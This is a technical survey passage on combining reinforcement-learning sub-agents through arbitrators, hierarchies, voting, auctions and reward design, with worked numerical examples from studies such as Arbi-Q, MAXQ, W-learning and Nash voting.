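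Suppose that both components have failed, that either one alone would keep the machine running, that a repair costs 6 and that a stopped machine costs 10. The best plan is one repair, at a cost of 6. If an agent repairs its component, the joint cost is 6 if the other does nothing and 12 if the other also repairs, an average of 9. If it does nothing, the joint cost is 10 or 6, an average of 8. Both agents therefore do nothing, and the machine stops. If a repair costs only 1, repairing has the lower average cost, so both agents repair when one repair would be enough. No choice of weights fixes this, because the joint reward isn't a sum of separate contributions. The totals would be right if each agent reported a value for every combination of repairs, but the number of combinations doubles with every component added.

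## A central agent that decides which sub-agent acts

When the sub-agents' rewards do not add up to the central reward, the sum of their Q-values does not measure an action's value under the central reward. Simpkins and Isbell therefore give the arbitrator its own reward, from which it learns which sub-agent should choose the action in each state. The sub-agents' rewards then matter only through the actions the sub-agents choose, and need not be related to the arbitrator's reward.

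The argument for this design is that the sub-agents' rewards don't determine how to balance their goals. A rabbit eats and avoids wolves, both to stay alive, but neither sub-agent's reward determines how much risk a meal is worth. The answer may differ between rabbits, so the designer has to supply it, most naturally in the arbitrator's reward. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas had already called for this kind of arbitrator, a "benevolent dictator", after proving that no arbitrator can be ideal, but they didn't specify how it would choose.

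The designer must write an additional reward for the central agent. To find one, Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking why the agent pursues each of its goals, or imagining the task as a video game and using the score as the reward.

### How Arbi-Q works

Simpkins and Isbell's algorithm, Arbi-Q, treats the arbitrator as an ordinary reinforcement learner whose "actions" are the sub-agents. Its Q-value Q(s, m) is the total discounted central reward it expects after letting sub-agent m choose the action in state s. Each step goes as follows:

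1. The arbitrator picks a sub-agent, usually the one with the highest Q-value in the current state.
2. That sub-agent picks an action, usually its favourite and occasionally a random one.
3. The central agent takes the action and lands in a new state.
4. The arbitrator uses the central reward to correct its Q-value for the sub-agent it picked.
5. Every sub-agent, picked or not, uses its own reward to correct its own Q-value for the action.

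The arbitrator corrects its estimates using the Sarsa rule, with sub-agents in place of actions and the central reward as the reward. This rule does not use the sub-agents' Q-values. Rescaling a sub-agent's rewards does not change which action it ranks highest, so it does not affect the arbitrator.

Simpkins illustrates the difference with an example in which a wolf stands between the rabbit and the food. The table shows his example with the rewards of the rabbit world, a discount factor of 0.9 and a very short lookahead.

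| | Step towards the food | Step away |
|---|---|---|
| Food sub-agent's value | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Wolf sub-agent's value | −0.80 | 0.19 |
| Sum | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Sum if the food rewards are ten times larger | 7.20 | 6.39 |

An arbitrator that adds the sub-agents' values sends the rabbit away from the wolf with the original rewards, but into the wolf with the larger food rewards. With either set of rewards, Arbi-Q's arbitrator values the food sub-agent at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 and the wolf sub-agent at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it puts the wolf sub-agent in charge.

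In their experiment with tenfold wolf rewards, Simpkins and Isbell paused training 100 times to measure the average central reward per step. The summing method, GM-Sarsa, settled at a clearly lower score than it had with matched rewards. Arbi-Q scored about as well as GM-Sarsa had with matched rewards, and the tenfold rewards did not lower its score. Arbi-Q also learned equally well with Q-learning and with Sarsa. Q-learning's inflated values do harm when an arbitrator adds them up, which Arbi-Q's arbitrator does not do.

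The comparison favours Arbi-Q in that it trained on the same central reward that Simpkins and Isbell used as the score. GM-Sarsa had only the sub-agents' rewards, so it could not learn that the balance between food and safety had changed. A single learner trained on the central reward would be equally unaffected by rescaling, because it has no sub-agents. Arbi-Q's advantage over a single learner must therefore come from something else, such as reusing existing modules or needing a smaller table.

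The saving in table size is modest. In the rabbit world, an arbitrator that sees the full state needs 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 Q-values, half as many as the single learner's 62,500, and the sub-agents need another 5,000. The arbitrator's table is smaller only because there are two sub-agents and four actions, so with four sub-agents the saving would disappear. An arbitrator that could ignore part of the state would save more, but Simpkins and Isbell concede that it may not be obvious which part can be ignored.

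### The cost of picking one winner

Arbi-Q's arbitrator chooses a sub-agent rather than an action, so apart from random exploration, the central agent can only take an action that some sub-agent values most. Suppose two sub-agents face a single decision among three actions, and the central reward is the sum of the values they assign to the chosen action.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
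| First sub-agent | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Second sub-agent | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 18 |

The arbitrator gets 10 whichever sub-agent it picks, although the third action, a compromise, is worth 18. More training cannot help, because the chosen sub-agent takes its own favourite action, and the compromise is not the favourite of any sub-agent. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge this limitation.

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address it with a system called GRACIAS. In each state, its arbitrator gives every sub-agent a weight between 0 and 1. The system then computes a weighted sum for each action and takes the action with the highest result:

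Q_joint(s, a) = w₁(s) × Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s) × Q₂(s, a) + …

The arbitrator learns from the central reward which weights work best in each state. If it gives one sub-agent a weight of 1 and the others 0, the system behaves like Arbi-Q. If it gives every sub-agent a weight of 1, the system adds the values as GM-Sarsa does. In the example above, the system chooses the compromise unless one weight is at least nine times the other.

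Weights can also cancel out a difference in reward scale, but the arbitrator has to find suitable ones. If it drew both weights at random in this example, it would choose the compromise 89% of the time. That figure would fall to 44% if the second sub-agent's values were ten times larger, and to 0.4% if they were 1,000 times larger. A large mismatch could therefore slow learning even though suitable weights exist.

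Weighting still cannot produce every compromise. If both sub-agents valued the third action at 4 instead of 9, no pair of positive weights would give it the highest weighted sum. The third action might still earn the highest central reward, for example if the agent does badly whenever it completely neglects either goal.

Gupta and colleagues tested GRACIAS in a version of the rabbit world, on a racetrack task and in the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs per method. For the test with mismatched rewards, they picked reward scales at which summing did badly. GRACIAS learned faster than the other methods and reached a good policy, while summing and Arbi-Q settled on worse ones. An ordinary deep Q-learner with no sub-agents eventually did about as well as GRACIAS, so the main benefit was speed. When the rewards matched, summing was slightly faster than GRACIAS at first, since it has no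 weights to learn. But even with matched rewards, summing never found a good policy in Qbert. Gupta and colleagues think this is because each subtask's importance changes from state to state, while a plain sum always weights the subtasks equally.

Gupta and colleagues found that Arbi-Q ends with a worse policy, which conflicts with Simpkins and Isbell's finding. A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. In the newer version of the rabbit world, the predator follows the rabbit almost all the time. Letting the food sub-agent choose the action is then nearly always dangerous, but the rabbit doesn't eat if the predator sub-agent chooses, so it constantly needs a compromise. Gupta and colleagues also point out that Simpkins and Isbell plotted the two methods on different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q was orders of magnitude slower than GM-Sarsa.

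GRACIAS has its own difficulty because the arbitrator and the sub-agents learn at the same time, so the same weights can lead to different actions as the sub-agents' Q-values change. Gupta and colleagues make the sub-agents learn faster than the arbitrator, so that each side can treat the other as nearly fixed. They prove that learning then converges, but only to a local optimum, which may be worse than the best policy.

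Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger gap between picking one module and blending several. Their agent had a policy for unlocking doors, a database of past behaviour, six written rules, and a new module that learned from the central reward. In a task where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, blending earned an average reward of 0.94 over ten runs and picking earned 0.02. In a task with lava to avoid, adding five modules that acted at random cut the reward for picking from 0.86 to 0.01, while the reward for blending stayed at 0.90.

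Wolf and Musolesi say the results were poor partly because picking one module cannot combine the modules' preferences, but this explanation is doubtful. Their blend is a weighted average of the modules' action probabilities. Picking a module at random, with the weights as the probabilities, and then drawing an action from it gives each action the same probability as the blend does. Both versions can therefore represent the same policies, so the gap must come from training, which was noisier for the version that picks. Unlike GRACIAS, neither version adds up Q-values to find an action that every module rates highly.

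### Setting rewards for subordinates

At every step, Arbi-Q chooses which sub-agent acts. Hierarchical reinforcement learning instead divides a task into successive subtasks. A higher level starts each subtask, which controls the agent until it ends.

Researchers often describe such a subtask as an option. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines an option by the states where it can start, the policy it follows, and the probability that it stops in each state. For example, a rabbit's option for returning to its burrow could start anywhere outside, follow the shortest path and stop at the entrance. An ordinary action is an option that lasts for one step. An option needs no reward if a programmer writes its policy, but an agent that has to learn the policy needs some measure of success. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, much of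 the research on learning options has been a search for suitable rewards.

In feudal learning, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in the early 1990s, a manager gives a worker a goal and rewards the worker for reaching it. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a room with three objects. The manager sends a message that stands for one of the objects, and the worker's reward rises as it gets closer to that object. The manager gets its own reward from the environment, so it can learn which goals are worth setting.

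A feudal hierarchy can have many levels. Only the top manager receives the environment's reward, a principle that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls reward hiding. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a sub-manager earns its reward for completing the task it was given, even if the result does not serve the goals of the managers further up. Under a second principle, information hiding, each manager sees only the level of detail that its own decisions require, and sub-managers do not know what tasks the higher managers have set.

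Feudal managers have more control than Arbi-Q's arbitrator, which can only choose among sub-agents with fixed goals. A manager can set a different goal when the last one led to poor results. Systems in which one language model assigns tasks to others have a similar structure.

In Dietterich's MAXQ method (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, 2000), the programmer defines a subtask by the states in which it ends. The subtask's reward is the ordinary reward collected along the way plus a pseudo-reward that depends on the state where it ends. The agent uses the pseudo-reward only for learning.

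Dietterich's main example is a taxi that has to fetch a passenger and deliver them. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. If the passenger is one square away and the destination is seven squares further on, the taxi needs ten actions (one move, the pick-up, seven moves and the drop-off), so the total value is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this value in parts, with −1 for the first move, 0 for the rest of the drive to the passenger, −1 for the pick-up, and 12 for everything after that. The parts add up exactly, as they do in Q-decomposition, but each one covers a stretch of time instead of a goal. The driving subtask takes only a target location as input, so the taxi can use it both to fetch passengers and to deliver them.

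### When a subtask done well harms the whole

Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a hierarchical policy. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more central reward. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Neither standard guarantees the best policy overall, because the hierarchy may exclude that policy. Dietterich chose recursive optimality for MAXQ because the agent can then learn a subtask without considering where it will be used.

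A simplified version of Dietterich's maze shows how the two standards differ. An agent starts in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal outside. It receives a reward of −1 for each step.

| Door | Reward until the agent leaves | Reward from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | −3 | −10 | −13 |
| Far | −5 | −2 | −7 |

Suppose one sub-agent handles leaving the room and another handles the rest of the journey. The first sub-agent's reward stops at the door, so it takes the near door for −3 rather than the far door for −5. The second then follows the shortest path to the goal. Each sub-agent performs its own task optimally, so the policy is recursively optimal. But it takes 13 steps when the hierarchy allows a policy that takes 7, so it isn't hierarchically optimal. More training wouldn't fix this, because the near door maximizes the first sub-agent's reward.

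The first sub-agent's reward is the central reward cut off too early, so its goal does not oppose the central one. The problem arises only when a subtask can end in more than one state. Dietterich says earlier researchers missed it because each of their subtasks had a single end state.

A careless definition can cause a worse problem, an endless loop. Suppose the subtask for the second room also counts as complete when the agent leaves that room by any exit. If a door back to the first room is closer than the goal, the agent goes back through it. The first subtask then sends the agent out again, and the two can alternate forever, each completing successfully. This agent fails the test of consistency over time because it keeps undoing its own progress. Dietterich fixes the bug by counting the second subtask as successful only when the agent reaches the goal, but he warns that such mistakes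 can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

### Making subtasks account for what comes next

The direct way to fix the two-door problem is to include later penalties in the reward for each exit. With pseudo-rewards of −10 at the near door and −2 at the far one, the totals are −13 and −7, so the sub-agent takes the far door. Rough guesses are enough here, because the sub-agent chooses the far door whenever its pseudo-reward is more than 2 higher than the near door's. But the programmer still needs some idea of what happens after each exit.

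The agent can also learn these values. In a method by Dean and Lin that Dietterich describes, the agent guesses the values, solves all the subtasks, recalculates the value of each exit from the results, and repeats. This eventually produces a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly can take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy. A faster alternative is to define two versions of the subtask, one rewarding exit by the near door and the other by the far door. The level above then learns which version to use, and its reward includes the rest of the journey.

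*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) passes the higher level's values for the possible exits, the states where a subtask can end, down to the subtask. It divides a Q-value into the reward while an action runs, the reward from then until the subtask ends, and the reward after that. MAXQ omits the last part unless the programmer supplies a pseudo-reward. That part is hard to learn directly because it can depend on almost anything that happens later, so the method learns how likely each exit is and combines those probabilities with the higher level's values.

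This method can ignore anything that the subtask cannot affect or that makes no difference to the higher level. For example, a taxi driver who owns shares does not need to check the stock market before deciding where to turn. Marthi and colleagues tested the method on a 6-by-6 taxi world with two waiting passengers. The recursively optimal learner ended up slightly worse than the hierarchically optimal ones because it did not account for where the taxi would be after a trip, and so took generous passengers to remote places too readily.

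Other methods let the subordinates learn from the central reward. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes the principle of reward hiding, so that workers receive the environment's reward as well as a reward for following the manager's goals. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) removes the need for separate subtask rewards by learning the options' policies and stopping rules together with the policy that chooses among them. Both approaches reduce the risk that a subordinate will learn behaviour that doesn't increase the central reward, but they probably make its behaviour harder to reuse, since it was learned for one particular task.

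Even with the right exit rewards, an agent can lose reward by sticking with a subtask for too long. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this loss in a small grid world where each step gives a reward of -1. They compared agents that finish each subtask before choosing another with agents that choose again at every step.

| What the policy was optimised for | Finishes each subtask | Chooses again at every step |
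|---|---|---|
| Finishing each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Choosing again at every step saved one step on average without any retraining, and retraining saved another three. Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step never hurts in a two-level hierarchy if the higher level's policy is already optimal for finishing each subtask. The guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies because the lower levels may pursue different rewards from the levels above them, so interrupting them can make the overall result worse.

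### Recent comparisons with single learners

*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) compares divided and single control in a simulated recycling plant. One task is to choose between two sorting modes, with a reward for keeping the materials pure. The other is to decide when to press the contents of five containers into bales, using either of two presses. The reward for pressing favours full containers and whole numbers of bales.

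The modular system had a sorting agent with 2 actions and a pressing agent with 11. The single agent chose among all 22 combinations, and its reward was the sum of the other two agents' rewards. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps. The researchers trained the sorting agent first, then the pressing agent alongside the finished sorter, so the two did not have to adapt to each other. They used one random seed for training and ten for testing.

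At first the agents could choose impossible actions, such as using a press that was already busy, which wasted a step. All the learned systems had negative total rewards, and the modular one did best. Blocking impossible actions greatly improved every learned system, and the single agent then finished slightly ahead of the modular one. A simple set of hand-written rules beat all of them in both conditions.

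Maus and colleagues conclude that specialisation helps mainly when the set of actions is hard to manage. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The modular system's two agents trained for 200,000 steps in total, twice as many as the single agent, and training used only one seed, so it is unclear how much the results depend on luck. The plant also does not test an arbitrator, because the two agents control different machines and never compete for the same action.

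*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* tests a learned arbitrator, but the four modules share one reward. The agent has to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. The paper compares the modular controller with two single networks of similar size, one with memory (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU) and one without. The table shows the average total reward per episode after training, over six runs.

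| Controller | Average reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with a learned arbitrator | −2,799 | 964 |
| Single network with memory | −3,778 | 628 |
| Single network without memory | −4,728 | 773 |

The modular controller's lead over the network with memory is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with six runs. None of the controllers did well. The penalty for each step close to the predator is at least 26 points, so even the best average score is equivalent to roughly 100 such steps in an episode of at most 256.

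The arbitrator could blend the modules' proposals, but by the end of training it gave nearly all the weight to one module at a time. The training objective penalized spreading the weight across modules, so this result does not show that compromises were useless in the task.

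## Voting, bidding and bargaining among sub-agents

Arbi-Q's arbitrator needs a central reward to learn from. Other researchers argue that, under the right rules of competition, sub-agents can each pursue their own reward without a central chooser and the whole system will still behave sensibly.

Voting, bidding and bargaining rules have to deal with misreporting, whether a sub-agent exaggerates strategically or its designer just wrote its rewards in large units. How well these rules work therefore depends largely on what each sub-agent reports and how much it loses by misreporting.

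### Obeying the sub-agent with the most to lose

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, put sub-agents in direct competition for control of a robot. Under his rule, the winner is the sub-agent that would lose most by not being obeyed. Suppose that the rabbit can go east or north, and its sub-agents have these Q-values:

| | East | North | Loss if the other sub-agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sub-agent | 5 | 4 | 1 |
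| Wolf sub-agent | −8 | 0 | 8 |

The wolf sub-agent stands to lose 8 and the food sub-agent only 1, so the rabbit goes north. If the rabbit instead followed the sub-agent with the highest Q-value, it would go east, because 5 is more than 0.

Adding the values also favours north here, by 4 to −3, but the two rules can differ when there are more sub-agents. If nine sub-agents each preferred east by 1, their total would outweigh the wolf sub-agent's 8, but W-learning would still send the rabbit north. Humphrys thinks summing is probably a bad idea with many sub-agents, because a majority with little at stake can overrule one that is about to lose its goal for good.

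In the learned version, each sub-agent i keeps a weight W for every state, and the agent takes the favourite action of the sub-agent with the highest weight. Each losing sub-agent then compares what it expected with what it got, and moves its weight towards

Q_i(s, a_i) − (r_i + γ × max Q_i(s′, a′))

where a_i is the action it wanted, and r_i and s′ are the reward and state that the winner's action produced. The winner's weight stays the same. An obeyed sub-agent loses nothing, so updating its weight would pull it towards zero until another sub-agent took over, and the competition would never settle.

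If the sub-agents share a set of actions, they can calculate their losses directly. In this negotiated version, a random sub-agent starts as leader, and every other sub-agent calculates how much it would lose under the leader's action. The one with the largest loss takes over if its loss exceeds the current leader's, and the process repeats until no sub-agent can take over. With eight sub-agents, this took 2.3 rounds on average.

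Under the formula's egocentric assumption, each sub-agent expects to get its way from the next step on. This does less harm in W-learning than when Q-values are summed, because W-learning always chooses some sub-agent's favourite action. In the two-goal example where summed Q-learning waits forever, waiting is neither sub-agent's favourite, so W-learning never waits. But it also can't find a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

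Humphrys tested these rules on a simulated house robot that had to put out fires, pick up dirt, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its charger.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each sub-agent seeing part of the state | 13.4 |
| Central switch trained on the central reward | 13.6 |
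| Highest Q-value wins | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

The selfish methods did well with help from a genetic search, which set the size of each sub-agent's rewards. The search bred populations of about 60 candidate settings for about 30 generations and scored them on the central reward, so that reward still shaped the result although the sub-agents never received it. The central switch had five sub-agents to choose from instead of eight. Humphrys described summing the Q-values but did not test it.

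The search was necessary because a sub-agent with larger rewards has larger losses and so wins more often. A sub-agent in W-learning can therefore benefit from misreporting its values. If the food sub-agent multiplied its values by ten, its loss would rise from 1 to 10, exceeding the wolf sub-agent's 8, and it would win without any penalty for exaggerating.

### Voting with a limited budget

One way to discourage exaggeration is to give each sub-agent a limited stock of votes. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried this with an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is a sub-agent with its own reward and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. The rewards of different theories have no obvious common unit, so Ecoffet and Lehman wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its reward scale.

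In Nash voting, each theory casts votes for or against every action at each step. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory's votes draw on a budget that has to last the whole episode. The theories learn to vote by training against one another, with the aim of reaching a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory can do better by changing only its own strategy.

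The tests were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, while deontology, as modelled here, counts only harm that the agent causes. When an episode contained a single decision, both theories used all their votes, since leftover votes were worthless. The theory with the higher credence therefore won, however many people were on the track. When an episode contained two dilemmas, the theories began to save votes for the one with more at stake.

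Nash voting also failed to compromise. In one test the agent had three options:

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, diverting the trolley is close to the best option for both theories. But each theory cast all its votes for its favourite option, so the agent followed the theory with slightly more credence and almost never diverted the trolley. The theories occasionally compromised when they were trained without knowing which opponent they faced. A theory can therefore still gain in Nash voting by voting as though it cared only about its first choice, although the budget limits how often it can do so. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but did not test, that a theory might steer the agent into situations that force its rivals to use up their votes.

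Their alternative, variance voting, does not let the theories choose their votes. The program calculates each vote from the theory's Q-values, which it learns for the agent's actual policy, much as Sarsa does:

vote_i(s, a) = credence_i × (Q_i(s, a) − average of Q_i(s, a′) over all a′) / σ_i

σ_i measures how widely the theory's Q-values typically vary between actions. Multiplying a sub-agent's rewards by ten also multiplies σ_i by ten, so the votes stay the same, and the tenfold wolf rewards that spoiled GM-Sarsa's policy would have no effect. Once the σ values settle, variance voting is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so Russell and Zimdars's argument for summing Sarsa values applies to it. In the trolley tests, variance voting responded to the number of people at risk and chose the compromise.

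Its weakness is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. The agent never chose it, but in many cases stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing instead. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the theories have equal credence, the trolley threatens two people in half of all cases and ten in the other half, and diverting it harms one person, which both theories value at −1. With ten people at risk, the votes compare as follows:

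| | σ for utilitarianism | σ for deontology | Utilitarian margin for diverting | Deontological margin against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without doomsday | 3.2 | 0.5 | 9/3.2 = 2.8 | 1/0.5 = 2.0 |
| With doomsday | 140 | 4.5 | 9/140 = 0.06 | 1/4.5 = 0.22 |

The utilitarian sub-agent now uses most of its influence to oppose doomsday, so it loses the vote on the trolley problem. Arrow's theorem implies that any deterministic voting rule without a dictator must either have this kind of flaw or override unanimous preferences.

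In variance voting, a theory gains nothing by exaggerating all its Q-values by the same factor, but if it could choose which values to report, it could gain by misreporting only some of them. Suppose utilitarianism reported that doomsday was no worse than doing nothing. Its σ would fall to about 3 and it would win the vote on the trolley, while deontology's accurately reported values would still be enough to rule out doomsday. Variance voting is therefore safe only when the program can read the sub-agents' true values.

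### Buying and selling the right to act

In an auction, sub-agents bid for the right to act, and the winner pays. In the bucket brigade, which John Holland introduced in the 1980s, each winner paid its bid to the previous winner. Eric Baum observed in 1996 that a sub-agent's ideal bid is the Q-value of its action. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues knew of no proof that such bidding would optimise a central objective, and designed an auction for which they could prove it.

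Each of their sub-agents controls one action. In every state all the sub-agents bid, and the highest bidder acts. It collects the central reward for that step and then sells the new state to the winner of the next auction. Its profit is

r + γ × (highest bid in the next state) − (second-highest bid in this state)

and the losing bidders get nothing. An action that leads to a valuable state earns a high resale price, so the value of a distant reward passes back through the chain of sales to the actions that made it possible.

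These sub-agents pursue only profit, all of which ultimately comes from the central reward. The design splits one task among self-interested sub-agents, but it does not reconcile sub-agents that already have rewards of their own, such as a food sub-agent and a wolf sub-agent.

The winner pays the second-highest bid because this gives each sub-agent a reason to bid exactly what winning is worth to it. Its bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. Suppose winning is worth 5 to a sub-agent and its highest rival bids 3. Any bid above 3 wins at a price of 3, for a profit of 2, so bidding more than 5 adds nothing and bidding less than 3 loses the profit. If the rival bids 6, an honest bid of 5 loses and costs nothing, while a bid of 7 wins at a price of 6, for a loss of 1. If winners paid their own bids, as in the bucket brigade, the sub-agent would do better to bid just over 3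 in the first case.

If each sub-agent's value for a state is fixed at the true Q-value of its action, honest bidding is best whatever the others do, and the best action gets the highest bid when all bid honestly. The guarantee is weaker in the market, where the value of winning depends on the next buyer's bid. Chang and colleagues prove that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium, so it is best for each sub-agent if the others are honest too.

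In other equilibria, the wrong bidder can act. Suppose winning is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben, but Ann bids 100 and Ben bids 0. Ann wins and pays nothing. Ben would have to pay 100 to outbid her, so neither gains by changing their bid. High bids also cause problems because the seller of a state receives the highest bid, while the buyer pays only the second-highest. A buyer can therefore inflate the price of a state without paying more, and earlier sub-agents learn to steer towards overpriced states. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

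Their remedy is to give every sub-agent a clone that controls the same action. When both bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives. Clones also make rash bids risky, because every bidder has a close competitor. Some bad equilibria remain, such as one bidder at 100 and everyone else at 0. The theorem shows that an optimal equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that learners will reach it.

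In the experiments, learners with clones usually came close. One task was a chain of states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end and a 20-step limit. Without clones, the sub-agents in two versions of the auction learned to bid almost nothing, and in a third a bubble led the sub-agent for going left to outbid the one for going right. None of the three found the best policy. The best version with clones gave the seller the second-highest bid, so payments always balanced even when the clones' bids differed by chance.

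In a navigation task, the auction also adapted faster than a single learner when the rewarded goal changed. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, based on credit assignment, the process of working out which decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. They illustrate it with a taqueria where one cook heats tortillas, another adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. If customers complain about bad meat, only the cook who adds it should change what they do.

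In one definition, credit assignment is modular if the correction to one decision gives no information about the corrections to others, given what happened and how the system made its decisions. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, are not modular because probabilities must add up to 1, so changing one affects the rest. Methods that learn from the summed rewards of several steps are not modular either, because those steps share the sum. Methods that learn from one step at a time are modular if the agent's path contains no cycles. For the whole learner to be modular, the parts that evaluate different actions must also share no parameters.

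In nine small transfer tasks, each of which changed one decision in a sequence of two or three, the auction adapted faster than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, by a factor of up to 13.9. It also adapted faster than a version of PPO with a separate network for each action, so separate networks alone don't explain the result. The advantage could come from one-step learning rather than from buying and selling, because Q-learning and Sarsa pass the same test when they store their values in tables.

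*Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023) uses bidding to combine two policies with separate objectives. Each policy receives a limited budget, and the two bid at every step for the right to choose the action. Each objective is a condition that is either satisfied or not, and the system must satisfy both. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games* (2026) extends the method to more than two policies. Designers build each policy as a winning strategy in a game against all the others, so it achieves its objective however the others bid, even if those bids are false. Such strategies exist only when the budgets are sufficient and the objectives are compatible.

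### Designing rewards for selfish learners

A designer can choose the sub-agents' rewards instead of designing the rules of competition. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer ask what reward each selfish learner should receive so that the group does well on a central reward, G.

A sub-agent's reward should agree with the central reward, G, and be learnable. Agreement means that if the sub-agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward rises exactly when G rises. Learnability means that its reward depends mostly on its own action, so it can tell what that action achieved.

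Giving every sub-agent G as its reward ensures perfect agreement but makes learning hard, because each sub-agent's effect on G is small compared with the variation caused by the others. Suppose that each of 100 robots collects either 0 or 1 item with equal probability, and every robot's reward is the total. Collecting an item raises a robot's reward by 1, but the other robots' results make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 5. With 1,000 robots, the standard deviation is about 16.

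Difference rewards remove much of this noise. A sub-agent receives G minus a quantity that depends only on what the others do. Since the sub-agent can't influence that quantity, subtracting it doesn't change which of its actions is best. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, compare two versions:

- The wonderful life utility subtracts the value G would have if the sub-agent had taken some fixed default action. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* likens it to the change in G if the sub-agent "had never existed".
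- The aristocrat utility subtracts the average value of G over the sub-agent's possible actions.

If the default action is "collect nothing", each robot's wonderful life utility is the number of items it collected itself, so all the noise disappears. In more complicated problems some noise remains, because perfect agreement and perfect learnability are generally incompatible.

The earlier example of two failed machine components (a repair costs 6, a stopped machine costs 10, and one repair is enough) shows what agreement does and doesn't provide. With "do nothing" as the default, each agent receives these rewards:

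| | The other does nothing | The other repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −6 − (−10) = 4 | −12 − (−6) = −6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If neither agent repairs its component, either can gain by starting to, so a stopped machine is no longer a stable outcome. But if both start at once, they waste a repair. Agreement guarantees only that G rises when one sub-agent improves its reward and the others don't change what they do. The group can still get stuck at an outcome that only a joint change would improve.

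Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on choosing a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out. A separate learner for each device decided whether to include it. With 100 devices and 200 time steps, learners that received G did badly, and those with the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility did up to twenty times better than a simple search. In *Decentralized Coordination via Task Decomposition and Reward Shaping* (Iscen and Tumer, 2013), 12 simulated rovers received a separate difference reward for each of 12 places to observe, and each rover headed for the place with the highest Q-value. The rovers learned faster and ended with a better policy.

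Sub-agents can't gain by misreporting under this method because they don't report anything. The designer calculates their rewards from G, which requires knowing or estimating what G would have been if a sub-agent had acted differently. The designer must also be free to replace the sub-agents' rewards, which may not be possible when reusing someone else's wolf-avoiding module.

### Bargaining between parties with different beliefs

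Sub-agents can disagree about facts as well as goals. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a robot, who agree in advance on a policy for a machine that will act for both. The same mathematics applies to two sub-agents with their own models of the world.

If the parties share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, the weights have to change over time. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always chooses the action that maximises

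w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that party 1's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the utility party 1 would expect from the action under its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are defined the same way for party 2.

Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and the machine then observes something that party 1 thought 90% likely and party 2 thought 30% likely. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so party 1's utility now counts three times as much as party 2's. After another observation with the same probabilities, it counts nine times as much.

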